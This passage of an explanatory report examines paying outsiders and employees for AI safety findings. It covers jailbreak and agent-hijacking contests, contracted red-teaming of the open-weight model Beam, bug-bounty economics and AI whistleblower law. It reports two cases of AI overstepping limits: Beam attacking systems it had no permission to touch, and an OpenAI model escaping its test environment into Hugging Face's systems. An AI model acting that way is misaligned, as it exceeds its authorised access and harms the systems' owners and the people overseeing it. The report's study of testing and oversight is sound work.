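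The contest's design limits how much that could affect the scores. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action. The paper also names the models that did badly. Amazon helped design the contest, yet 51% of the attacks in the retest worked on its Nova 1 Premier, one of the worst results. Sponsors have more influence over what a contest tests. An agent that an outsider can hijack harms the developer's customers, and the two most recent contests in which these companies took part were both about hijacking.

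The newer of the two began in October 2026 with the relaunch of the Arena. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The site therefore has exercises and certificates for beginners.

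It also offers its best performers a way into paid work, as earlier contests did. In 2025 the top ten could skip ahead to job interviews at Gray Swan and the British institute. The public Arena contains only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted people who sign NDAs test models, sometimes with the safeguards off.

### Hired testers before a release

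Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the model, for free and retrain it to remove its refusals. The company cannot take back downloaded copies or add a filter to them, so testing before release is especially important.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,000 hours of testing with the contractor Handshake and 500 with another, Mercor. The testing covered 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, an average of about 115 hours each. By comparison, participants in Anthropic's public test spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. But the contractors worked throughout Beam's development, and Reflection used the failures they found to train the next version, which isn't possible in a contest on a finished product.

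Reflection's account of those 1,500 hours doesn't include the price or the number of failures. It gives more detail about two specialist firms. One of them, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that tried each harmful task up to 200 times. Few attempts succeeded in any field, but the attacker eventually succeeded on most tasks involving cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content or hijacking, and on fewer than half of those involving biological or chemical weapons.

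Gray Swan also tested how Beam behaves when nobody is trying to trick it. In one hacking exercise, Beam could succeed only by attacking systems it had no permission to touch, and it did so in four of five runs. When it could succeed within the rules, it stayed within them all five times. Jailbreak bounties would not pay for this result, because no user defeated a safeguard, but a contract can cover it.

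In tests by the security firm Irregular, Beam completed between 43% and 60% of separate hacking tasks, depending on the category, but none of the longer scenarios that required a complete attack. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat. Such a finding is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, and a contract, unlike a prize, can specify how much effort they must make.

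Contracted testers do report bad news. SecureBio's finding about an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to supply a better version before release. But the developer chooses the testers, the questions and usually what to publish, which is a weakness. Handshake and Mercor, for example, also supplied many of the conversations in Reflection's own safety benchmark, so anything they overlook could be missing from both tests.

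Levermore thinks outside contractors avoid most of the conflicts employees face when testing their own company's product or their colleagues' work, though they are a less varied group than bounty hunters. That seems right about loyalty to colleagues, but a testing firm with only a handful of possible clients still has a financial reason to keep them happy.

Government testers do not depend on developers for their pay, and the British institute has no product to sell. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Despite its independence, the institute may need a developer's cooperation to test a model early. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind committed to give the British government early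 or priority access to their models.

### Paying for a capability

Irregular's work on Beam and the British institute's cyber range both measured what models can do. Most bounties and contests instead pay people for getting a model to do something it should refuse. In a 2023 study, Levermore proposed three programmes and preferred the one that would pay the public to demonstrate capabilities.

| Programme | Run by | Open to | What wins | Top prize | Estimated cost, besides staff time |
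|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | An independent testing body | Anyone | A dangerous capability that earlier testers had not found | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Company contest | The developer | Anyone | Whatever a panel finds most useful, within broad criteria | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Private test | An outside organiser, with the developer's consent | About 20 vetted people | Broad criteria, with a panel deciding | $100,000 | $260,000 |

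The company contest is an improved version of the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, with published examples of what went wrong. In the private test, hunters would pass a background check, sign an NDA and spend a week with an unreleased model. Their expenses would be paid.

In the capability programme, a testing body such as METR would first examine a model and decide which further abilities would count as dangerous. It would publish precise criteria and offer rewards from $1,000 upwards, depending on how difficult and informative each demonstration was. Anyone with ordinary access to the model could then try to show that it can do more than the testing body had found. The body would check each claim, pay for the valid ones and publish whatever was safe to publish. Levermore expected nobody to win the largest prizes.

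The argument for precise criteria is that skilled people will commit weeks of work only if they know what counts as success. People who had organised other AI prizes told Levermore that vague criteria put such entrants off. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested that for dangers nobody has thought to list, a bounty hunter could propose a demonstration and the organiser could set a price before the work began.

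Precise criteria for capabilities are hard to write. If an experienced virologist gets a chatbot to produce a good laboratory plan, the judge has to work out how much of the plan came from the virologist. Hunters would also have to get past the public version's safeguards, and because they could test that version only after release, the warning would come late. Without the developer's consent, hunters may lose their accounts, and the testing body may lose the developer's trust.

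None of the programmes described so far combines an independent judge, open entry and a prize for crossing a capability threshold. Gray Swan's contests have open entry and, in 2025, had government experts to hear appeals, but they paid entrants for getting models to break rules. The British institute measures capabilities with its own staff. Perhaps the closest is Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a hacking contest with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants may use AI agents, and the organiser wants to learn where the agents do better than people. But a person can win without using AI, which would show nothing about what a model can do.

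The capability programme would be easier to try with models like Beam. Hunters don't need an account to use a downloaded copy, so no company can ban them, and they can remove the model's refusals before starting. Irregular has already identified a threshold that Beam did not reach, which is to complete a whole attack without help. A prize for getting Beam to do this would test whether its 0% score in Irregular's tests reflects the limits of the model or of the testers.

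## Do larger rewards bring better reports?

AI bounties are too new and too secretive to show what larger rewards achieve, but software companies have paid for bug reports for decades. When Google roughly tripled its top rewards in 2024, it received many more of the reports it most wanted and only somewhat more reports overall. Since then, AI tools have made reports very easy to produce, and many teams that run software bounties are struggling to review them.

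### Bounties against hired staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Bounty hunters had found 28% of the flaws that Google patched and announced in Chrome in that period, and 24% of those that Mozilla patched and announced in Firefox.

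Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, and the study judged both cheaper than hiring full-time researchers. SecurityWeek put the advantage at between twofold and several hundredfold. One reason is that hunters are not paid for searches that fail, and few of them earned anything close to a salary. The most common number of rewards per winner was one.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective, using data from the bounty platform HackerOne, where Ng worked. But that doesn't mean larger bounties are better. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) cites research in which programmes that paid more received more reports. That could be because famous companies pay well and also attract more bug hunters. A better test is to look at what happens when one company changes its rewards and little else changes.

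### Google's price rise of July 2024

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's July 2024 increase in the rewards for its main bounty programme, which it had barely changed since 2013. They all held positions at Google and could use its internal records. The maximum reward for the company's most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important systems hardly changed.

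The researchers counted distinct security flaws that Google had confirmed. From January 2023 to December 2024 there were 957, reported by 487 hunters. The researchers stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools spread in 2025 and other companies raised their own rewards. For comparison, they tracked two Google programmes whose price lists stayed the same.

If reports were already rising before July, a plain before-and-after comparison would credit the money with too much. The researchers therefore also fitted this equation to the monthly counts:

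Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT

Y is the number of flaws in a month, and T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before that July and 1 from then on. β₀ measures any existing trend, β₁ measures any jump in July, and β₂ measures any change in the trend afterwards.

They also calculated an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. If the average payment and the number of flaws both double, the elasticity is 1.

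| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

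Across all flaws, Google got few additional reports for the extra money. These averages imply that its monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw reported. The cost is so high because Google also paid more for flaws that hunters would have reported at the old price. The equation also showed no clear jump in the total number of flaws reported.

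The most valuable reports increased far more. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional tripled, and reports of flaws in Tier 0 systems rose about tenfold. Tier 0 was the only group in the table with a statistically significant jump in July. Neither comparison programme had a significant rise in reports of any kind of flaw.

The Tier 0 figure is uncertain because it compares about six flaws in the 18 months before the change with about 20 in the six months after. Google also redrew the categories in its price list that July, so some of the increase may come from new labels. Tier describes the system under attack rather than how bad the attack is, and severe flaws rose by only 55% even though the average payment for them more than tripled. The larger rewards seem to have drawn hunters towards Google's most important systems more than towards the most damaging attacks.

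Experienced hunters produced much of the gain, and medium-value flaws became a smaller share of the total, which suggests that people changed targets. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found far more than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues think there are two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. Professionals choose where to spend months of work, and the size of the reward affects that choice.

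By late 2025, Tier 0 and high-merit reports were becoming less frequent, possibly because hunters had already found the easier flaws. The study also can't show how many of the flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

### The hunter's choice

A hunter who has found a flaw can report it, sell it or publish it. Looking only at self-interest, reporting is the best choice if

p × R + V > A

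R is the reward, and p is the chance that the company accepts the report. V is the reputation the hunter gains by reporting. A is the value of the hunter's best alternative, selling or publishing the finding, minus the expected losses from risks such as a lawsuit.

In an invented example, the reward for reporting a flaw is $10,000 and the chance of acceptance is 80%. Reporting also earns the hunter a reputation worth $1,000, while selling the flaw would bring $6,000 after allowing for the risks. Reporting is worth $8,000 + $1,000 = $9,000, so the hunter reports. The company then doubles the reward to $20,000 but adds a vague rule that a flaw must have "serious real-world impact", and hunters come to expect only a 20% chance of acceptance. Reporting is now worth $4,000 + $1,000 = $5,000, so the hunter sells despite the larger reward.

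Vague rules probably do more harm than this calculation suggests. A hunter with rent to pay may prefer a guaranteed $4,000 to a one-in-five chance of $20,000, and a rejected report can damage a hunter's rating on a bounty platform. Competition also lowers p, since companies normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Someone who hasn't started looking must also subtract the cost of the search and allow for the chance of finding nothing.

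In July, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, replaced its ranges of possible rewards with one fixed sum for each severity level, because ranges "create uncertainty for researchers and overhead for our team". A fixed sum makes R easier to predict, though the hunter still has to guess which level GitHub's staff will choose.

The value of the alternative to reporting, A, varies widely. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws for use in attacks, offer far more than bounties do but want only a few kinds of flaw. Most flaws would therefore sell for little elsewhere, so a company doesn't need to match the brokers' prices to get reports of them. Many hunters would also refuse to sell to a broker at any price.

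### When reports became cheap

The inequality leaves out the effort of writing the report, which used to be small compared with the effort of finding a flaw. With AI, people can now write a convincing report without finding anything.

The free data-transfer tool curl, which has billions of installations, was one of the first projects to give up its bounty. The bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* why it stopped paying at the end of January. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real security flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Some reports described crashes that had never happened.

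The curl project paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so a report with a 5% chance of being confirmed was worth almost $60 to its sender. That is good pay for ten minutes with a chatbot, though not for a day's research. Doubling the reward would have doubled the expected payment for bad reports as well as good ones.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but it can't have been the only cause. Other open-source projects also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly over the same period.

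After curl stopped paying, reports kept arriving and their quality improved. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an April post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%. In May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage Willison quotes in *The pressure* (2026). By late October, curl was getting about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had almost disappeared since spring and that people had used AI for all of the hundreds of recent reports. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, estimates that good and bad submissions have each increased tenfold across the industry.

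Bounties are meant to pay people for the time they spend searching, but the scarce resource is now the time to check what they find. Slides for Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), cite an example from the firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not counting fixes.

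Reviewers also have to decide which real bugs are security flaws. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed security flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project confirmed five. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, because the proposed fix would have created the flaw the report warned about.

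The project had meanwhile begun to raise its standard for the lowest level of severity, so it might have accepted more of the 45 if they had arrived a year earlier. Nobody lost money, because curl no longer pays. But if a paying programme raised its standard in the same way, p would fall for every hunter, including those already partway through a search.

### Which remedies have worked?

Companies and projects have tried at least six remedies, and none has clearly reduced the load while keeping the good reports.

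By April 2026, HackerOne had paused the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). Without the fund, Node.js stopped paying too. Curl's made-up reports disappeared within months of its last payments, but AI tools improved over the same months, so it is hard to tell what caused the change. Google's open-source bounty, by contrast, was still paying when invalid reports led the company to stop accepting product flaws on 1 October (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). This fits the idea that money attracts junk reports, though Google may be counting real but harmless bugs as invalid.

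In March, Google began asking for stronger evidence that a flaw was real, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Seven months later it closed that part of the programme anyway. In May, GitHub also began to require a working demonstration of the harm, and started giving merchandise instead of cash for minor findings. Requiring a demonstration rules out invented flaws but is less effective against trivial ones, because AI can now produce a demonstration in what Stenberg calls "a prompt or two".

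**Limiting each person's reports.** In August Apple capped the number of reports each person can have open, which raised concerns that credible reports would be delayed (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). A cap will shorten the queue, but it restricts a hunter who has found ten serious flaws as much as one who has ten guesses.

**Separating proven hunters from the rest.** From 27 July, GitHub has paid much more to members of an invitation-only programme:

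| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub admits researchers to its private programme after one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they build a record. The design fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a few skilled people produce much of the value and respond to higher pay. Its weakness is that a newcomer whose first finding is critical gets only a third of the private rate for the kind of flaw a broker is most likely to want. GitHub announced the split before it could measure the effect.

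**Automated sorting.** Bounty platforms now use AI to sort AI-written reports. HackenProof handles 70% of submissions without a person and aims for 85% by the end of the year, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Those figures measure saved labour, not how often the software rejects a serious flaw, which matters to hunters because every wrong rejection lowers p.

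Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of its submissions in recent years fell below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, but argues that exhausted volunteers need the change to keep going. AI companies could also ask for public reports of jailbreaks that produce rude jokes, but not of jailbreaks that help someone make a weapon.

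### What carries over to AI models

The Google result suggests that an AI company should raise its rewards only for the hardest and most important findings. It also suggests letting more people take part, because some of Google's gain came from a few very productive newcomers. A company that admits only approved applicants could double its rewards without reaching such people.

People who find jailbreaks can often get attention by publishing them instead of reporting them. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media. An AI company that requires permanent silence takes that attention away and also reduces V, because a hunter can't build a reputation on work that nobody may see. The company would have to pay more to get the same report.

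Duplicates are harder to define for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Google treats two reports as duplicates if they trace back to the same underlying problem, but with two differently worded jailbreaks there is no line of code to compare. The company could block the first and test whether the second still works, but the result would depend on how broad the fix is. A narrow fix would leave the second jailbreak working, so it would look new, while a broad fix would block it and its finder might get nothing. The bounty hunter can't know in advance which fix the company will choose.

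Longpre and colleagues also found that companies don't normally share the reports they receive, so two companies could each pay full price for a jailbreak that works on both their models.

Chance also affects whether a report is accepted. Suppose a jailbreak works 30% of the time and the judge tries it three times. The report has a 66% chance of passing if one success is enough, but a 3% chance if all three attempts must succeed. With a $10,000 reward, the expected payout is about $6,600 under the first rule and $270 under the second. A company that wants reports of unreliable but dangerous jailbreaks therefore has to publish how many attempts the judge will make and how many must succeed.

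Finally, a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may work on the next, and developers replace their models every few months. A repaired software flaw usually stays repaired, so a bounty on old code gradually leaves fewer to find. Comparisons that count patched flaws, like the one by Finifter and colleagues, would therefore overstate a jailbreak bounty's value for money. Retesting old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, can recover some of the lost value.

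## Which laws would pay an AI company's employee for a disclosure?

Bounties and contests pay outsiders for showing what they can get a model to do, so they don't suit an employee who has seen a company's private test results. The main US reward laws pay only if the company broke a law, for example by deceiving investors or cheating the government. Laws and bills written specifically for AI mostly forbid retaliation without offering a reward.

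LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical case in which a company's tests show that its new model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. Under these laws, whether the employee could claim a reward depends more on what the company told its investors and customers than on how dangerous the model is.

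### How an SEC award works

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws that protect investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, it must pay people whose information leads to a large penalty. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The employee sends the SEC a tip before the authorities ask for the information. An anonymous tipster needs a lawyer, and must tell the SEC who they are before receiving any money.
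2. The SEC checks that the information is *original*. It must come from the employee's own knowledge or analysis, be new to the SEC, and do more than repeat news reports or court records.
3. The SEC investigates and wins a case. The tip must have prompted the investigation or contributed significantly to its success.
4. The SEC or a court orders the company to pay more than $1 million, which can include fines, repaid profits and interest.
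5. The SEC announces the result on its website, and the employee has 90 days to apply for an award.
6. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The share depends partly on how much the tip helped.

If the SEC ordered a company to pay $20 million and collected $15 million of it, the employee's award would be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. If the SEC ordered the company to pay only $900,000, the employee would get nothing, however valuable the tip.

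In LawAI's case, the employee could use this programme if the company had told investors that its tests found no serious danger. The lie would have to be about something a reasonable investor would care about. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Dodd-Frank may help AI employees when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. The rules against fraud also cover private companies that sell shares. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving investors about what its technology could do.

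The SEC normally doesn't pay lawyers, compliance staff or internal auditors for reporting violations they learn of through their work, though compliance staff and auditors can qualify if they report the violation internally and wait 120 days. An AI company could argue that its safety testers count as compliance staff. If it won, the testers, who have the best evidence, would have to wait four months to qualify for payment, and the model might already be public by then.

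Outsiders can also claim awards, because "original information" includes a person's own analysis. An outside red teamer who showed that a company had lied to investors about its safeguards could, in principle, get an award.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, passed in 1863, punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. It lets a private person sue them on the government's behalf and keep part of what the court awards. According to Luskin, whistleblowers' tips account for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of what the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023.

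The employee files the lawsuit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to investigate and often takes much longer. If the department takes over the case and wins, the employee usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the employee can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. On a loss of $10 million, the company would owe $30 million before penalties, and an employee whose case the department took over could get $4.5 million to $7.5 million of that.

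The False Claims Act would help LawAI's employee if the company had sold the model to a government department and falsely certified that it had passed the safety tests in the contract. The false statement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. If the company sold the model only to private customers, or if the contract had no terms about safety, the employee would probably have no case. Unlike the SEC programme, the Act has no $1 million minimum and doesn't depend on a regulator choosing to act, but the employee needs a lawyer willing to spend years on the case.

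### Why a lawful danger earns nothing

Suppose instead that the company in LawAI's example made no promises about biological weapons to investors or customers, so it deceived nobody, and that no law forbade it to release the model. The government would then have nothing to fine it for, so there would be no fine for the employee to receive 30% of. Neither law would pay for the employee's information, even though it might matter far more to the public than a tip about inflated sales figures.

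Tying rewards to fines helps lawmakers because the wrongdoer's money covers the reward and a court or regulator confirms the report before anyone is paid. Luskin observes that Congress typically offers awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI.

Laws that protect whistleblowers have the same gap. California's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers the most important one for AI staff, covers reports that an employer has broken a law or regulation. A federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who hands over the results of a lawful but alarming test could therefore be fired and sued.

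In 2026 OpenAI was testing a model's hacking abilities when the model broke out of the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government, because there might have been no violation to report at the time.

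### AI laws that protect but do not pay

Lawmakers have begun to protect people who report dangers as well as violations:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Senate bill, introduced in May 2025 | None, but the whistleblower can win double back pay and damages |
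| SB 53 (California) | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, and specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Nobody directly; the state's labour law protects employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
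| AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Whistleblower protection applies since August 2026 | For general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these laws would pay the employee in LawAI's example, but most would offer some protection. SB 53 would probably protect the employee, since it covers expert-level help with biological weapons, provided the danger was great enough. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. While SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI pointed out that it would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final version doesn't list that danger either.

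SB 53 also makes some dangerous conduct illegal. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it forbids false statements about those risks. If the company had promised in its plan to hold back any model that could help make biological weapons, the release would break the law, and California could fine the company up to $1 million. The employee would receive none of that money, even if California copied the SEC's rules, because those rules pay only when sanctions exceed $1 million and a single maximum fine would not.

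EU law comes closer to penalizing the release of a dangerous model. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards could itself be a violation. The possible fines are also much larger. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million, and a 10% share of that fine would be €30 million. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports but offers no such reward.

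The federal bill would fill the main gap in protection. The law covering federal employees has used the bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not taken it to require an imminent catastrophe. Whistleblowers would complain to the Labor Department first and could then go to court, and no employment contract could waive their rights. Luskin wants the bill to also cover employees who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures.

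Some AI staff already have similar protection because many large AI developers sell to the military. Federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (text at congress.wiki, 2026). Neither the existing law nor the bill would pay employees for a disclosure.

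Bills that create new duties for developers could matter more for rewards than bills that protect whistleblowers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities. Under such a law, hiding LawAI's test results would be a violation, and if lawmakers attached a fine, an employee could receive a share. A July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

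Federal action could also remove some existing duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If it overrode the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without comparable replacements, employees would have fewer violations to report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use contracts to weaken existing laws. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a broad agreement or give up equity they had already earned in the company. LawAI explains that the terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public facts.

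Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI. They complained that their confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

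In a separate complaint in 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the head of the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, obtained the letter. According to Luskin, the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements made staff give up any whistleblower compensation, required OpenAI's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities, and made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

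An employee bound by such a waiver could still report fraud and would face the same risks, but would receive no award. The SEC treats these waivers as obstructing whistleblowers. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that required staff to waive their awards.

The SEC could do this because its Rule 21F-17 makes it a violation to impose an agreement that impedes reporting. The SEC doesn't have to wait for the company to enforce the agreement, or find an employee who stayed silent because of it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The AI bills would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but without a rule like the SEC's, a company would risk little by writing one. The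 agreement could still keep employees silent, because they often don't know that it is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting anyway.

They also want the law to say explicitly that taking back equity is illegal retaliation. Staff at a private AI company often cannot sell their shares on an open market and must wait for sales the company arranges, so the company may be able to hurt them without firing them. It is unclear whether the current bills cover this, and a court might treat the value of private shares as too speculative to compensate.

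Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Laws against retaliation compensate only people who win such a dispute, and they usually aim to restore what those people lost. A reward doesn't require proof of retaliation.

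### The bill that would pay for reports of chip smuggling

The US bill that has come furthest towards paying whistleblowers in the AI industry is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which concerns hardware. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. The Act would reward people who report export control violations to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes* says the programme follows the SEC's model.

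The text the Senate passed (congress.wiki, 2026) would reward only original information, at 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. People who are not US citizens could claim rewards, which matters because many witnesses to smuggling live abroad. Employees who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

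The bill has no $1 million threshold, so it is more generous than the SEC programme in that respect. But under the bill the government "may" pay an award, whereas Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay everyone who qualifies. The bill also generally excludes compliance and internal audit staff, with no exception for threats to people's lives. They could still claim if they had to act to prevent significant financial harm, if the company was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since they reported the problem internally.

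The informant also gets paid only if the government collects the fine. According to Senator Rounds, at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled transactions worth more than $100 million, so a fine could be very large. But if the network has no assets in the United States, the fine might never be paid, and the informant would get nothing. An informant would earn more by reporting an American supplier that had knowingly sold to the network.

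The U.S. Senate weakened the deadlines in the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) before passing it. As introduced, the bill gave officials 180 days to finish most investigations and required them to update the whistleblower every 30 days. The version that passed calls for investigations of a "reasonable" length and an update every 90 days. These deadlines matter to a whistleblower who may have left a job and is waiting for an award.

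An AI company's employee could use the law to report that the company was secretly sending restricted chips abroad, but the employee in LawAI's example could use it only if releasing the model also broke an export rule.

### Will either bill pass this year?

The Senate passed the chips bill without opposition on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced its own version the month before, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The last step listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is "held at the desk", meaning the House had received the Senate's bill but had neither voted on it nor sent it to a committee.

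In June, Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill for 2027 with nearly the same protections as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Congress treats the defence bill as essential to pass, and Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors, but not unpaid red teamers or academics.

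A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three measures on chips: a role for Congress in approving exports, new rules for tracking chips, and pressure on allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. It mentions neither the chip rewards nor the AI whistleblower amendment, but the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and could still include either. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

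### Paying without a fine

To pay an employee for revealing a danger that breaks no law, a reward program can't depend on fines. Beri and Baker have proposed an AI whistleblower office that would pay for disclosures. If lawmakers gave such an office its own budget, it could pay for information about dangers as well as violations. For example, it might pay for test results that a company had hidden, or for evidence that an unreleased model could carry out a cyberattack by itself.

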